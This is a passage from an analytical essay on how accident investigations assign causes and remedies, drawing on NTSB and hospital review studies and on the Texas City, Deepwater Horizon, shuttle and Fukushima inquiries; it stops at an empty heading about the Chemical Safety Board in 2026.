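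Brown (2000), in *Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking*, analysed the persuasive language of the official report on Beverley Allitt, an English nurse who murdered children in her care. He treats such a report as a story with unusual authority. The inquiry team arranges confusing evidence into a single account, so readers feel that the events were understandable and that the authorities can prevent a repeat. This helps restore confidence in the hospital and the wider health service. An account that traced the danger to how the whole service works would be less comforting.

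These authors do not all spell out when a review should reach structural causes, but their arguments suggest roughly the following.

| Theory | When a review should reach structural causes | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | The people who commission the review would not have to pay for the remedy | Owners' own investigators blame design and management as often as outsiders do |
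| Boin and colleagues | A strong coalition wants reform, or the leaders are new and have no record to defend | Long-serving leaders submit their own policies to review as readily as new ones |
| Birkland | Investigators can finish before anyone has to announce a response | Hurried reports fit the evidence as well as slow ones |
| Brown | The public would not believe an account that blamed only a few individuals | Inquiries regularly leave readers with less confidence in the institutions, and nobody tries to repair it |

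### Can these theories be wrong?

The main objection to these theories is that their supporters can use them to explain any review after the event. If a report blames the operator, supporters can say that the powerful protected themselves. If it blames the minister, they can say that a rival coalition was stronger, or that the government sacrificed one person to save the institution. They can even explain a scathing report that leads to reform as a way of restoring confidence.

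Boin and colleagues set out three hypotheses about independent commissions. Greater independence might increase a commission's influence on policy, make no difference, or reduce its influence by provoking lobbyists and defenders of the status quo. Boin and colleagues recommend using the three in combination, but some combination fits every possible result, so the hypotheses can only be tested separately. Birkland's theory has a related weakness because, as he accepts, it is difficult to test whether anyone has learned from a disaster.

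The Swedish hospital death is a small test of the simplest version of this view, that dependence on the organisation keeps investigators from looking higher up. All three bodies, including the independent board, blamed departures from normal practice close to the death. If dependence were the reason, the board should have found more distant causes than the hospital did. Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the agreement to a strong shared habit of thought among people who analyse such events, which fits the view that methods and accident models matter. The test is limited because it covers one death, it was the only medical case the board had ever investigated, and the board could address only regulators.

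The inquiries in *Conclusions* are also hard for the power theories to explain, for a different reason. *Conclusions* lists eight inquiries and marks only one, the commission on the 2001 attacks, as obstructed by the government. The true number is probably higher, because the paper also describes the Belgian attempt to narrow the dioxin inquiry and warns that governments can resist less openly. Even so, most of the reports were critical, and several examined whole systems of regulation or management. In three of the eight cases, the inquiry called for broad reforms and had no effect on policy.

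Judges led both the inquiry into contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario, and the inquiry into the collapse of a banquet hall in Israel. Both reports criticised official failings, and neither government obstructed the work. Ontario made major changes to its water laws and its oversight of the industry, while Israel changed nothing. Differences in independence can't explain this. A difference in political support might, but only if somebody measures that support directly instead of inferring it from the outcome.

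On this evidence, power affects government inquiries mainly after they report. In company investigations it seems to act earlier, while investigators are deciding what they dare to write. Comparing drafts with published reports would help test this. If structural recommendations often disappear after managers or lawyers have read the draft, the case for the power theories becomes much stronger. If the drafts never contained any, the cause could be the method or self-censorship, and researchers would have to interview the investigators in confidence to find out which. A better test would give teams the same evidence and method, and randomly vary only who commissions the report and who will read it. Accidents with several investigations, such as the Texas City refinery explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, come closest to this in practice.

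Boin and colleagues are themselves unsure that inquiries should try to settle structural questions. Experts can usually establish which part broke, but it is much harder to prove that a budget cut caused the crisis, and opponents of reform can offer an equally convincing story. Boin and colleagues want an inquiry to establish the direct causes authoritatively and then open a political debate about reform, rather than close the matter with a fixed list of reforms. They also want people to ask at the start whether the crisis was preventable or resulted from a risk that society had chosen to run. This approach suits a public inquiry better than a company's internal investigation, because a company has no parliament to take up the debate.

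## The view that procedural fixes are often right

The explanations from method and from power both assume that reviews neglect structural causes and that this is a fault. Some safety researchers argue that good investigators report structural causes quite often, while others argue that a reviewer who settles for a checklist or a training course may be making a sensible choice.

### How often investigators blame individuals

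Human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, according to *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. Figures like this have led many people to think that investigators look for culprits. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson tested the claims, which they had often heard at safety conferences, that investigators blame most accidents on human error and stop as soon as they find someone to blame.

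The two researchers used the 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. Thirty covered aviation, 28 railways, 21 roads, 16 shipping, 11 pipelines and eight hazardous materials. The board states a probable cause for each accident and often adds contributing factors. Each researcher independently split these statements into single causes and sorted them by type. They classed mistakes by operators and maintenance staff as individual causes, failures by companies and regulators as organisational causes, and faulty or badly designed equipment as a separate category.

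One of the reports covers a coach that ran off a road in Victor, New York, in 2002. The probable cause was that the driver had not rested enough and fell asleep. The board also mentioned a second driver who saw how tired he was and did nothing, poor oversight by both the coach company and its parent company, and the lack of passenger restraints. One of the researchers counted two individual causes, two organisational causes and one design cause.

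In one researcher's count of the causes across all 114 reports, organisations accounted for 50% and individuals for 31%. In the other's, they accounted for 49% and 32%. Depending on the researcher, only 15 or 16 reports cited individuals but no organisation, while 33 or 40 cited organisations but no individuals. Aviation fitted the researchers' case least well. Organisations accounted for only slightly more of the causes than individuals did, and nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals but no organisation.

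These results are consistent with the figure of 70% to 80%. Individuals appeared in 70% or 73% of the aviation reports, but usually alongside other causes. Someone who hears that human error contributes to three out of four accidents can easily forget that a company or a regulator may have contributed to the same accidents.

The count does not show how much weight the board gave each cause. Holloway and Johnson separate probable causes from contributing factors only for the road accidents. Individuals outnumbered organisations among the probable causes, by 22 to 15 in one count and 23 to 19 in the other, but organisations were more common among the contributing factors, by 21 to 9 and 22 to 9. So the board did report organisational causes, but it tended to treat them as secondary, as it later did at Lexington.

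### What hospitals recommend

Researchers who study hospitals have mostly counted remedies instead of causes, and their results look much worse. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 reviews that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. The review teams proposed remedies in 106 of them. In one case, staff had left a surgical sponge inside a patient. The team decided that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective and that human error had been a factor, and proposed going over the policy again at a staff meeting.

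Other studies rate remedies by action strength. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) rated the recommendations in every root cause analysis of the most serious events in public hospitals and other health services in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 300 investigations from three Australian states in 2022 and 2023, and also classified the causes. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 reports from 2021 and 2022 by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, a national body that was independent of the hospitals and regulators it examined.

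| Study | Who investigated | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway and Johnson | National transport board | Causes | About 50% organisational, 31–32% individual |
| Kellogg and colleagues | One hospital's own teams | Remedies | Training 20%, process changes 19.6%, reinforcing existing policy 15.2% |
| Hibbert and colleagues | Local health services | 1,137 remedies | 8% strong, 44% medium, 48% weak |
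| Bowditch and colleagues | Local health services | Causes and remedies | Causes: 47% about people, 19% organisational. Remedies: 6% strong, 51% medium, 43% weak |
| Peerally and colleagues | National health care board | 39 remedies | None strong, 3 intermediate, 36 weak |

The firmest finding is that strong remedies are scarce. This also holds in hospitals outside these studies. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier research on local health care investigations, reports that less than 7% of recommendations were strong or system-focused. The split between medium and weak remedies is less reliable, because researchers draw the line in different places. For example, although both are procedural fixes, Bowditch and colleagues rate revising an existing policy as medium, while Peerally and colleagues rate creating a new one as weak.

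A strong remedy also need not be structural, as with the shatterproof bottles. One strong recommendation in the newer Australian study was to alter an electronic form so that only a fairly senior doctor could change the criteria for an emergency call. That change doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it leaves the hospital's staffing and budget as they were. The counts of remedies therefore show that hospitals rely heavily on people remembering what to do. The count of causes is better evidence that investigators overlook structural causes.

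### Why the counts differ

Part of the difference comes from comparing causes in one place with remedies in another. An investigator can blame a coach company for failing to supervise its drivers, an organisational cause, and then recommend a written supervision policy, which would count as a weak remedy. The English board's investigators did consider the higher levels, since their reports drew on AcciMap, a charting method based on Rasmussen's levels, but nearly all their recommendations were still weak. The NTSB's recommendations might also look less impressive than its list of causes if someone rated them on the hospital scale.

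But organisational causes made up only 19% of those the Australian hospitals named, compared with about half of those the NTSB named. Differences in categorisation exaggerate this gap. Bowditch and colleagues put local protocols and job aids, which made up 17% of the causes, under tools and technology, while Holloway and Johnson would probably have attributed many of them to the company. Counting all of these as organisational, along with the 2% from outside the health service, brings the total to 38%. The category for people also includes the patient's own medical condition, which is not an error.

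The hospitals did about as well as the NTSB on the narrower charge that investigators stop at the first person they can blame. Of the 300 hospital investigations, 32 (11%) named only causes to do with people. Of the 114 NTSB reports, 12 or 13 (also about 11%) cited individuals without citing any organisation or equipment. More worryingly, 70 of the hospital investigations named no contributing factor.

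Time probably explains some of this. The New York hospital carried out about 38 reviews a year. A team of six to eight people usually met once or twice and had to finish within 30 to 60 days. The NTSB produced about 13 major reports a year for the whole country. Its road accident reports listed at least four causes each on average. The average was 3.1 in the Australian investigations and 2.4 in the 214 hospital reports from Hong Kong that Kwok, Mah and Pang reviewed.

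Independence explains less than one might expect about the strength of a board's recommendations. The English health care board was a standing national body, like the NTSB, and made no strong recommendations. Yet the US Chemical Safety Board, also independent, has often recommended inherently safer processes. The Chemical Safety Board can directly recommend that a company use less of a dangerous substance, whereas the English board sent its recommendations almost entirely to national organisations, whose main tools are guidance and policy. Peerally and colleagues accept that weaker recommendations may be appropriate at that level if local hospitals then turn them into something stronger, but their interviews suggest that this is difficult.

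Many of the hospital cases were serious, and a patient had died in 39% of the New York reviews that led to remedies. But hospitals see the same kinds of event repeatedly, and a team that has reviewed several lost sponges may propose the usual remedy. Remedies seem to be even worse for more routine incidents. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposals were weak or vague, or lacked any specific action.

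The defence is therefore right about the causes that one respected board reports after major accidents, but it is wrong if it means that reviews in general recommend strong remedies. Most of the evidence against that claim comes from hospitals, which carry out far more reviews than transport boards.

### Reason's doubts about remote causes

Procedural fixes may be common and still be the right choice. Support for this view comes unexpectedly from James Reason, whose work encouraged a generation of investigators to look for latent conditions. In the late 1980s he argued that organisations should concentrate on these conditions because they can find them before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict. But in 1997 he worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*).

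Reason (2015), in *Error Management in Aviation*, a set of lecture slides, lists five concerns about remote factors:

- They have little causal specificity, meaning that they don't lead to one kind of accident in particular.
- The managers of the system can't control them, and mostly nobody can solve them.
- Many systems share their effects.
- The more exhaustive an inquiry is, the more likely it is to find them.
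- They are present on normal days as well as on the day of the accident, and only causes closer to the event tell the two apart.

The solvent spill illustrates the last concern. The store had been in the basement for a year, and technicians had carried hundreds of bottles up the stairs without dropping one. The store's location can't explain why a bottle broke that day. The missing carrier and the technician's hurry come closer to explaining it.

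However, a condition that is always present can still raise the risk. Laboratories with basement stores may break three times as many bottles as laboratories with a store next door. An investigator couldn't learn this from one broken bottle, but could from the records of 200 laboratories. Hibbert and colleagues suggest that health services might spend less time investigating similar incidents one by one and more time analysing them together. Reason's objection gives good grounds to distrust a single inquiry's conclusions about budgets or culture, but weaker grounds when the same conclusions come from comparing many sites.

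His fourth concern affects the evidence on both sides. If any sufficiently thorough inquiry will find remote factors, a long list of them may reflect the investigators' effort more than the factors' importance. This applies both to the long lists from CAST and to the NTSB's large share of organisational causes.

Reason concludes that widening the search for causes has greatly improved the understanding of accidents but may be bringing diminishing returns for prevention. He suggests returning attention to individuals, including those whose skill or courage averts disaster. He puts this tentatively, and in 2000, three years after first raising his doubts, he still wrote that people's working conditions are easier to change than human nature.

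Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) raised a similar worry at a seminar of air safety investigators in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*. They thought industries were applying Reason's model so rigidly that an investigation could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even when the main cause was ordinary human error. An investigator whose form has a box for management failures may feel obliged to fill it, and blaming a manager for a vague "lack of leadership" is as unfair as blaming a pilot for inattention.

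In the NTSB count, between 29% and 35% of the reports cited an organisation and no individual, so investigators can leave the operator out. Someone would have to reread the evidence in those cases to learn whether the operators made no important mistake or the board left one out.

### The practical case for a procedural fix

The weaker remedy also has practical advantages. The head of the laboratory can order staff to use the padded carrier today and check on the stairs next month whether they do. Moving the store needs head office's approval and perhaps a builder. Spills are so rare that nobody could tell for years whether the move had helped, and by then the laboratory may have changed in other ways. If the carrier proves a nuisance, the head can easily drop the rule, whereas a badly placed new store will be there for a decade.

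Procedural fixes may also sometimes work better than their "weak" ranking suggests. *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety* reports before-and-after analyses in which staff training and the adoption of new policies were associated with lower suicide rates among patients. These comparisons can't rule out that the rates were falling for other reasons, and the same analyses also linked suicide rates to staff turnover, which is a structural condition.

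That label rests on less evidence than its wide use implies. Kellogg and colleagues admit that no trials had tested how well root cause analysis or its proposed remedies worked. The ranking of remedies in hospitals draws mainly on experience in other industries and on the judgement of safety experts and front-line staff. A connector that fits only one socket plausibly prevents more errors than a lecture, but nobody has measured by how much across the range of hospital work.

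The defence of procedural fixes is weaker because managers could easily test them but mostly don't. Staff at the New York hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, despite a review of every case. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the remedies. The hospital performs about 35,000 operations a year, so even an excellent system would probably fail now and then, and nobody knows how many objects staff would have left behind without the reviews. Still, if the same event recurs after several reminders, a team has some evidence that reminders are not enough.

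Procedural fixes also add up to more work than each one suggests. Kellogg and colleagues give the number of proposed remedies as 731 in one place and 499 in another. Even the lower figure is more than one a week for eight years in a single hospital. No nurse or surgeon would have had to follow all of them, but each new check takes time from the older ones. National bodies have the same problem. A senior official told Peerally and colleagues that "we're drowning in it" because so many organisations were producing recommendations.

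### Weighing effect against adoption

A reviewer may have to choose between a weak remedy that firms will adopt and a strong one that they probably won't. To compare them, the reviewer can multiply the share of accidents each remedy prevents at firms that adopt it by the share of firms that adopt it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose an industry can expect 100 more accidents of a certain kind over the next ten years, spread evenly among its firms. A checklist would cut a firm's accidents by 10%, and 95% of firms would adopt it. A redesign of the equipment and work schedule would cut them by 60%, but only 15% of firms would pay for it.

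- The checklist prevents 100 × 10% × 95% = 9.5 accidents.
- The redesign prevents 100 × 60% × 15% = 9 accidents.

The checklist is slightly better overall than the structural fix, although it is only a sixth as effective where firms use it. A reviewer can recommend it without being cowardly or badly trained.

The result changes if the redesign also prevents other kinds of accident. A checklist usually covers one task, but exhausting schedules and awkward equipment can cause many sorts of mistake. Suppose the industry can also expect 200 accidents of other kinds, and the redesign would cut those by 20% wherever firms adopt it. That prevents another 200 × 20% × 15% = 6 accidents, so the redesign now prevents 15 in total, compared with 9.5 for the checklist. Cutting the other accidents by just 2% would also have put the redesign ahead.

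One of Reason's objections to remote factors is that they affect many systems. This makes them less useful for explaining a single accident, but it is also the main reason to fix them, because one remedy can help in several places. A review that considers only a repeat of the same accident will therefore tend to undervalue structural remedies. Terms of reference that ask how to prevent "a recurrence" create this bias.

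The result also depends heavily on the adoption rate. Even without the bonus, the redesign prevents more accidents than the checklist if 16% of firms adopt it instead of 15%. Real adoption rates may be much higher. At the completion rates in the earlier health care study, about 73% for strong actions and 98% for weak ones, the redesign would prevent 44 accidents of the original kind and the checklist fewer than 10. That comparison rests on few strong actions, and it overstates their adoption rate because the organisations had already agreed to carry them out. But it does suggest that reviewers should check how often managers really refuse strong remedies before dropping one as hopeless.

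A reviewer could recommend both the checklist and the redesign. If firms decide on each separately, and the redesign removes the same share of whatever accidents the checklist leaves, the two together prevent about 24 accidents, including accidents of other kinds. But firms may adopt the checklist and then consider the matter closed. If that reduced adoption of the redesign from 15% to below about 6%, the industry would have been better off with a recommendation for the redesign alone.

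### Why strong remedies are rarely adopted

Critics of procedural fixes can accept this arithmetic but object that it takes the 15% as given. If power decides what reviewers recommend, the low rate is much of what needs explaining. Firms may reject the redesign because it is poor value, or because the people who would pay for it are not the people who get hurt.

The English interviews offer some evidence for the critics. Investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they sometimes had to soften a recommendation because the organisation receiving it called it unachievable, and that the money or political will for the right remedy was lacking. So a weak recommendation in a published report may have been stronger originally. The hospital studies all count published recommendations, and may therefore underestimate what the investigators thought necessary.

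The organisations receiving the recommendations had a different explanation. One official complained that the investigators had not made a business case, measured the scale of the problem or worked out what the remedy would cost. The complaint is fair, because a health service that spends millions on a redesign can't spend that money on nurses, and an investigator who has studied a handful of cases may not know which would save more lives. Peerally and colleagues propose that the board publish the likely costs and the steps required alongside its recommendations. If adoption then rose, poor evidence would have been part of the problem. If organisations still refused well-costed remedies that would clearly save lives, the critics' explanation would look better.

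Low adoption is also a better excuse for a weak remedy when it comes from an outside investigator than from the company itself. An investigator with no power to compel anyone can reasonably treat the 15% as a fact about the industry and recommend the checklist. A company's directors can't use the same argument about their own company, because they decide whether it adopts the redesign. If the company's review of its own accident calls a structural remedy unrealistic, it is partly predicting that the company would refuse to adopt it.

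## Industrial accidents that were investigated more than once

If companies are poor judges of what they would refuse to do, outside investigators of the same accident should go further than the company's own team. A few accidents were investigated more than once, by different groups, and offer a rough test of this. The best documented is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180.

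### What happened at Texas City

The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators restarting a unit after a month of maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, although the written procedure required draining during filling. Just after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and a backup alarm had failed.

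The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the safety valves and ran into a 1950s disposal drum, whose stack vented directly into the open air. The liquid erupted from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or around temporary trailers, and the nearest trailer was 121 feet from the drum.

### Three mandates

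BP asked one of its senior executives, John Mogford, to lead its investigation. Six of the other nine team members worked at the refinery, three of them as union representatives. The team's terms of reference, reprinted in its interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), allowed any reasonable line of inquiry into what happened and why, but required the team to concentrate on the circumstances leading to the explosion and "avoid doing a general safety audit".

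That August the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent panel as well. BP agreed, and in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt* the board's chairman thanked the company for paying for it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) became known as the Baker Panel after its chair, the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, who devised CAST. The panel's charter covered safety culture and corporate oversight at all five of BP's US refineries. Under the charter, members were not to "affix blame" for any past event or repeat the board's search for the root causes of the explosion.

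The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency independent of both BP and the regulators, had the widest mandate. Its investigators examined the refinery, BP's management in London and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. They carried out 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

| | BP's own team | Baker Panel | Chemical Safety Board |
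|---|---|---|---|
| Time after the explosion | 8 weeks (interim), 8½ months (final) | 22 months | 24 months |
| Causes: equipment and staff | Operators overfilled and overheated the tower; the stack was unsafe | Heavy overtime and weak training across the refineries | Faulty instruments misled tired, poorly trained operators |
| Causes: local management | Supervisors were absent; trailers stood too close | Managers tolerated serious departures from safe practice | Managers allowed the restart despite known faults and had not investigated earlier releases |
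| Causes: company | Repeated reorganisation blurred responsibilities | The board and executives did not lead on preventing major accidents | Executives cut costs and pressed for production; the board's oversight was poor |
| Causes: regulator | None listed | Outside its charter | OSHA made too few thorough inspections and had too few specialists |
| Causes: government | None listed | Outside its charter | None among its key findings |
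| Main remedies | Remove the stack; improve supervision, training and procedures | Ten changes to leadership and safety management; an independent monitor for five years | Changes by BP's board, OSHA, the union and industry bodies |

### How far up each investigation went

BP acknowledged in its interim report that the startup procedure was out of date, but concluded that the accident would not have happened if staff had followed it. The Chemical Safety Board agreed that they hadn't followed it and asked why. Most earlier startups had also produced high liquid levels, and the procedure didn't deal with such recurring problems, so operators had come to believe that they could alter it. They were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. An earlier assessment had recommended a second operator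 at the control board for every startup, but managers had not assigned one.

Several of these conditions saved money, and the board traced them to BP's executives, who had set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005. The refinery's bonus scheme based half of the bonus on cutting costs and a tenth on safety. Its only safety measure for 2003 and 2004 was the rate of personal injuries.

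A low injury rate mostly reflects how well a company prevents falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which are frequent enough to count. It is a poor measure of the risk of a rare explosion, which depends on things like corroded pipes and broken gauges. BP's *Texas City Final Report* (2005), the press release announcing the team's final report, cited a fall of more than 70% in the refinery's injury rate as a sign of earlier progress. The Chemical Safety Board and the Baker Panel both concluded that such figures had misled BP about its safety.

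The Chemical Safety Board named cost-cutting as a cause, whereas the Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources to save costs. These findings are compatible, since a budget cut can make a refinery dangerous without anyone intending it. But the panel was also told not to examine the causes of the explosion. Its members were eminent outsiders, and it was mainly their charter that limited what they could conclude about the accident.

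BP's team proposed stronger remedies than its list of causes would suggest. It recommended removing the stack, one of the strongest measures that any of the three proposed. BP and the refinery's previous owner had passed up several chances to connect the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely. BP's engineers proposed doing so in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP's investigators also noticed that reviews of earlier incidents on the unit had concentrated on training and procedures. Even so, Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* shows that many of their own proposals dealt with supervision, training and procedures.

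The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could make recommendations to organisations that BP's team had no authority over. For example, it asked the American Petroleum Institute to write new guidance on where refineries may put trailers. In a review published 20 years after the explosion, the board described another company's refinery, in Superior, Wisconsin, that had adopted the kind of precaution the board had wanted. In 2013, the refinery began requiring blast-resistant trailers for contractors during major maintenance. Physical remedies like this are easy to copy and check, unlike a recommendation that directors show leadership.

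### Deepwater Horizon and what BP had learned

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's head of safety, Mark Bly, led the company's internal investigation, which published its report that September. His team listed eight failures, including cement that let oil and gas through, a pressure test that the crew misread, and emergency equipment that did not seal the well. They drew the failed defences as slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Several failures involved Transocean or the cement contractor, Halliburton, and none concerned BP's budgets or senior executives.

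President Obama's National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported in January 2011. It largely accepted BP's account of the physical causes, and its chief counsel said he agreed with about 90% of BP's findings. But the commission traced the technical failures to poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also criticised the Minerals Management Service, which was responsible for both regulating offshore drilling and collecting revenue from it. The commission concluded that the problems were industry-wide and that a similar disaster could happen without major reform.

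The Deepwater Horizon reports make a cleaner comparison than those on Texas City, because the presidential commission published only about four months after BP and Congress had not given it the power to compel witnesses. Extra time or legal force therefore can't explain much of the difference. The investigators' mandates probably explain more, since the president had asked the commission to recommend reforms of offshore drilling, while BP's team had to explain one blowout. BP also faced enormous claims, and a finding against its executives could have been costly.

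The commission found that many risky decisions had saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended that, but its counsel had seen no evidence of people knowingly giving up safety to cut costs. Investigators at Texas City had likewise linked cost savings to danger but could not show that anyone had consciously traded safety for money.

The government split up the Minerals Management Service in 2010 and 2011, separating safety inspection from revenue collection. This was a structural change, but it began before the commission reported.

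BP had three years before the blowout to act on the structural findings about Texas City. It appointed a former member of the Baker Panel to monitor its refineries and introduced a new safety management system across the company. But in October 2009 OSHA proposed an $87 million fine, mainly because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to correct in 2005. BP disputed this, then agreed in August 2010 to pay $50.6 million. The Chemical Safety Board, which also investigated the blowout, concluded that BP and Transocean still gave more attention to personal injuries than to signs of a coming disaster. Executives of both companies were visiting the rig on the day it exploded, and one topic of the visit was the rig's seven years without a serious injury.

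BP had missed similar lessons before. After a series of accidents in 2000 at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, Britain's safety regulator advised that company directors should monitor the risk of major accidents. BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from Grangemouth. In its 2007 report, the Chemical Safety Board found that a number of managers, including senior executives, knew little about those lessons.

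The structural findings on Texas City may have prevented some refinery accidents, though nobody knows how many. The Baker Panel's charter covered five refineries, and drilling belonged to a different division. But a finding about the whole company should also have changed how BP ran its rigs, and the 2010 blowout suggests it had changed little there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) had asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in preventing accidents like the one at Texas City. In November 2010, seven months after the blowout, BP gave a board seat to Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had served on the Baker Panel.

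### Challenger, Columbia and the normalization of deviance

The Chemical Safety Board took its approach to Texas City from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and that board had learned from the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber O-ring seals in one of the booster rockets. A commission appointed by President Reagan and chaired by William Rogers reported four months later. It found that engineers at the booster manufacturer had argued against launching in such cold weather, that their managers had overruled them after NASA objected, and that NASA's most senior managers never heard about the dispute.

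The Rogers Commission examined more than the seals. It criticised the pressure to fly more often and NASA's weak safety organisation, and it recommended changes to both. Many readers nevertheless came away believing that managers had known the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years on the records and came to a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Over several years they and the engineers had come to accept damaged seals as normal, through a process that she called the "normalization of deviance". It went roughly like this:

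1. A shuttle returned with damage to an O-ring that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that there was still a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk.
3. The next flights came back safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation.
4. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

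Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it, so replacing them would probably not have helped. The weakness of this explanation is that every complicated machine shows oddities, most of them harmless. If NASA had grounded the shuttle for each one, the shuttle would never have flown, and the fatal deviation is much easier to recognise after the accident.

Vaughan's argument gained support from the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck its left wing during launch in January, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven more people. The design rules prohibited foam from hitting the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs, and NASA had gradually begun to treat this as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused.

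The Columbia Accident Investigation Board hired Vaughan, who helped write a chapter comparing the two accidents. The board concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. In a passage that the Chemical Safety Board later reprinted, it complained that investigators usually find the broken part and the person closest to it, and then "replace or retrain the individual responsible". The board traced the causes as far as the White House and Congress, which had underfunded the shuttle programme and never settled its purpose.

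NASA redesigned parts of the fuel tank, started inspecting shuttles in orbit, and gave engineers outside the shuttle programme more authority over technical standards. An outside group judged that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations the board wanted carried out before the next launch. NASA launched anyway in July 2005, but the tank lost another large piece of foam, and the next flight was a year later. President Bush had meanwhile decided to retire the shuttle, and its retirement in 2011 removed the hazard.

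The 22 shuttle flights after the Columbia accident all returned safely, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three even without any improvement.

The two inquiries also suggest that independent investigations do not always produce lasting change. The Rogers Commission was independent, and NASA adopted some of the structural reforms it recommended, including a new safety office at NASA headquarters. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board found that the safety organisation still lacked the independence and resources to challenge the managers who ran the shuttle.

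### Fukushima and the limits of going higher

Investigators can also settle on causes that are too general. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and published its report in July 2012. Much of the report was specific. The commission found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out the power, and that the regulators had let the industry influence their rules.

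In his preface to the English version of the Fukushima commission's report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits of Japanese culture such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis replied in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture was a cop-out, because it meant that no individual had to take responsibility. It also leads to no remedy, because no minister can change a country's culture by order.

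The Onagawa nuclear plant, run by another Japanese company, was closer to the centre of the earthquake but shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. The two companies shared a national culture, so culture alone can't explain why only one plant melted down. This is the strongest form of Reason's complaint about remote causes. TEPCO's failure to prepare for a tsunami it knew was possible is also a structural cause, but it helps explain the difference between the plants, and somebody could have corrected it.

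TEPCO's own reports on the Fukushima accident changed with the people overseeing them. In June 2012 the company's internal investigation blamed the accident mainly on a tsunami larger than anyone had expected. That October a reform group that answered to a committee of mostly outside experts admitted that the company could have prepared better. TEPCO had held back partly because it feared that new safety measures would encourage lawsuits and protests.

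### What the comparisons cannot show

In most of these cases the deeper review also came later. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board took two years, while BP produced its first report in eight weeks. More time helped BP's own team, which added five underlying causes between its interim and final reports under the same leader. These included a lack of trust among the workforce, confused responsibilities and managers' failure to make process safety a priority. But none of the five was a budget cut or a decision made in London, so even with more time BP's investigators identified only some of the deeper causes.

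The investigations were also not independent of each other. BP shared its evidence with the Chemical Safety Board, and the board could draw on the Baker Panel's findings, which came out two months before its own. The last investigators will tend to look the most thorough, partly because others have already worked out how the accident happened.

It is also hard to separate the effect of who investigated from the effect of how they did it. The Chemical Safety Board was independent, but it had deliberately copied the Columbia board's way of looking for organisational causes. A company team with the same instructions might have found more than BP's did. At the Swedish hospital, where no investigator had such a model to follow, the independent board did not look for causes above the level of the hospital.

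These were also huge disasters, which attract presidential attention, well-known inquiry chairs and large budgets. The cases can show that outside investigators with a wide mandate sometimes identify causes that a company's own team leaves out, but not how often this would happen after ordinary accidents, or that the extra findings were correct. Political theories of inquiries would predict much the same pattern, so the cases don't settle whether BP's investigators failed to see the higher-level causes or chose not to name them.

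### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

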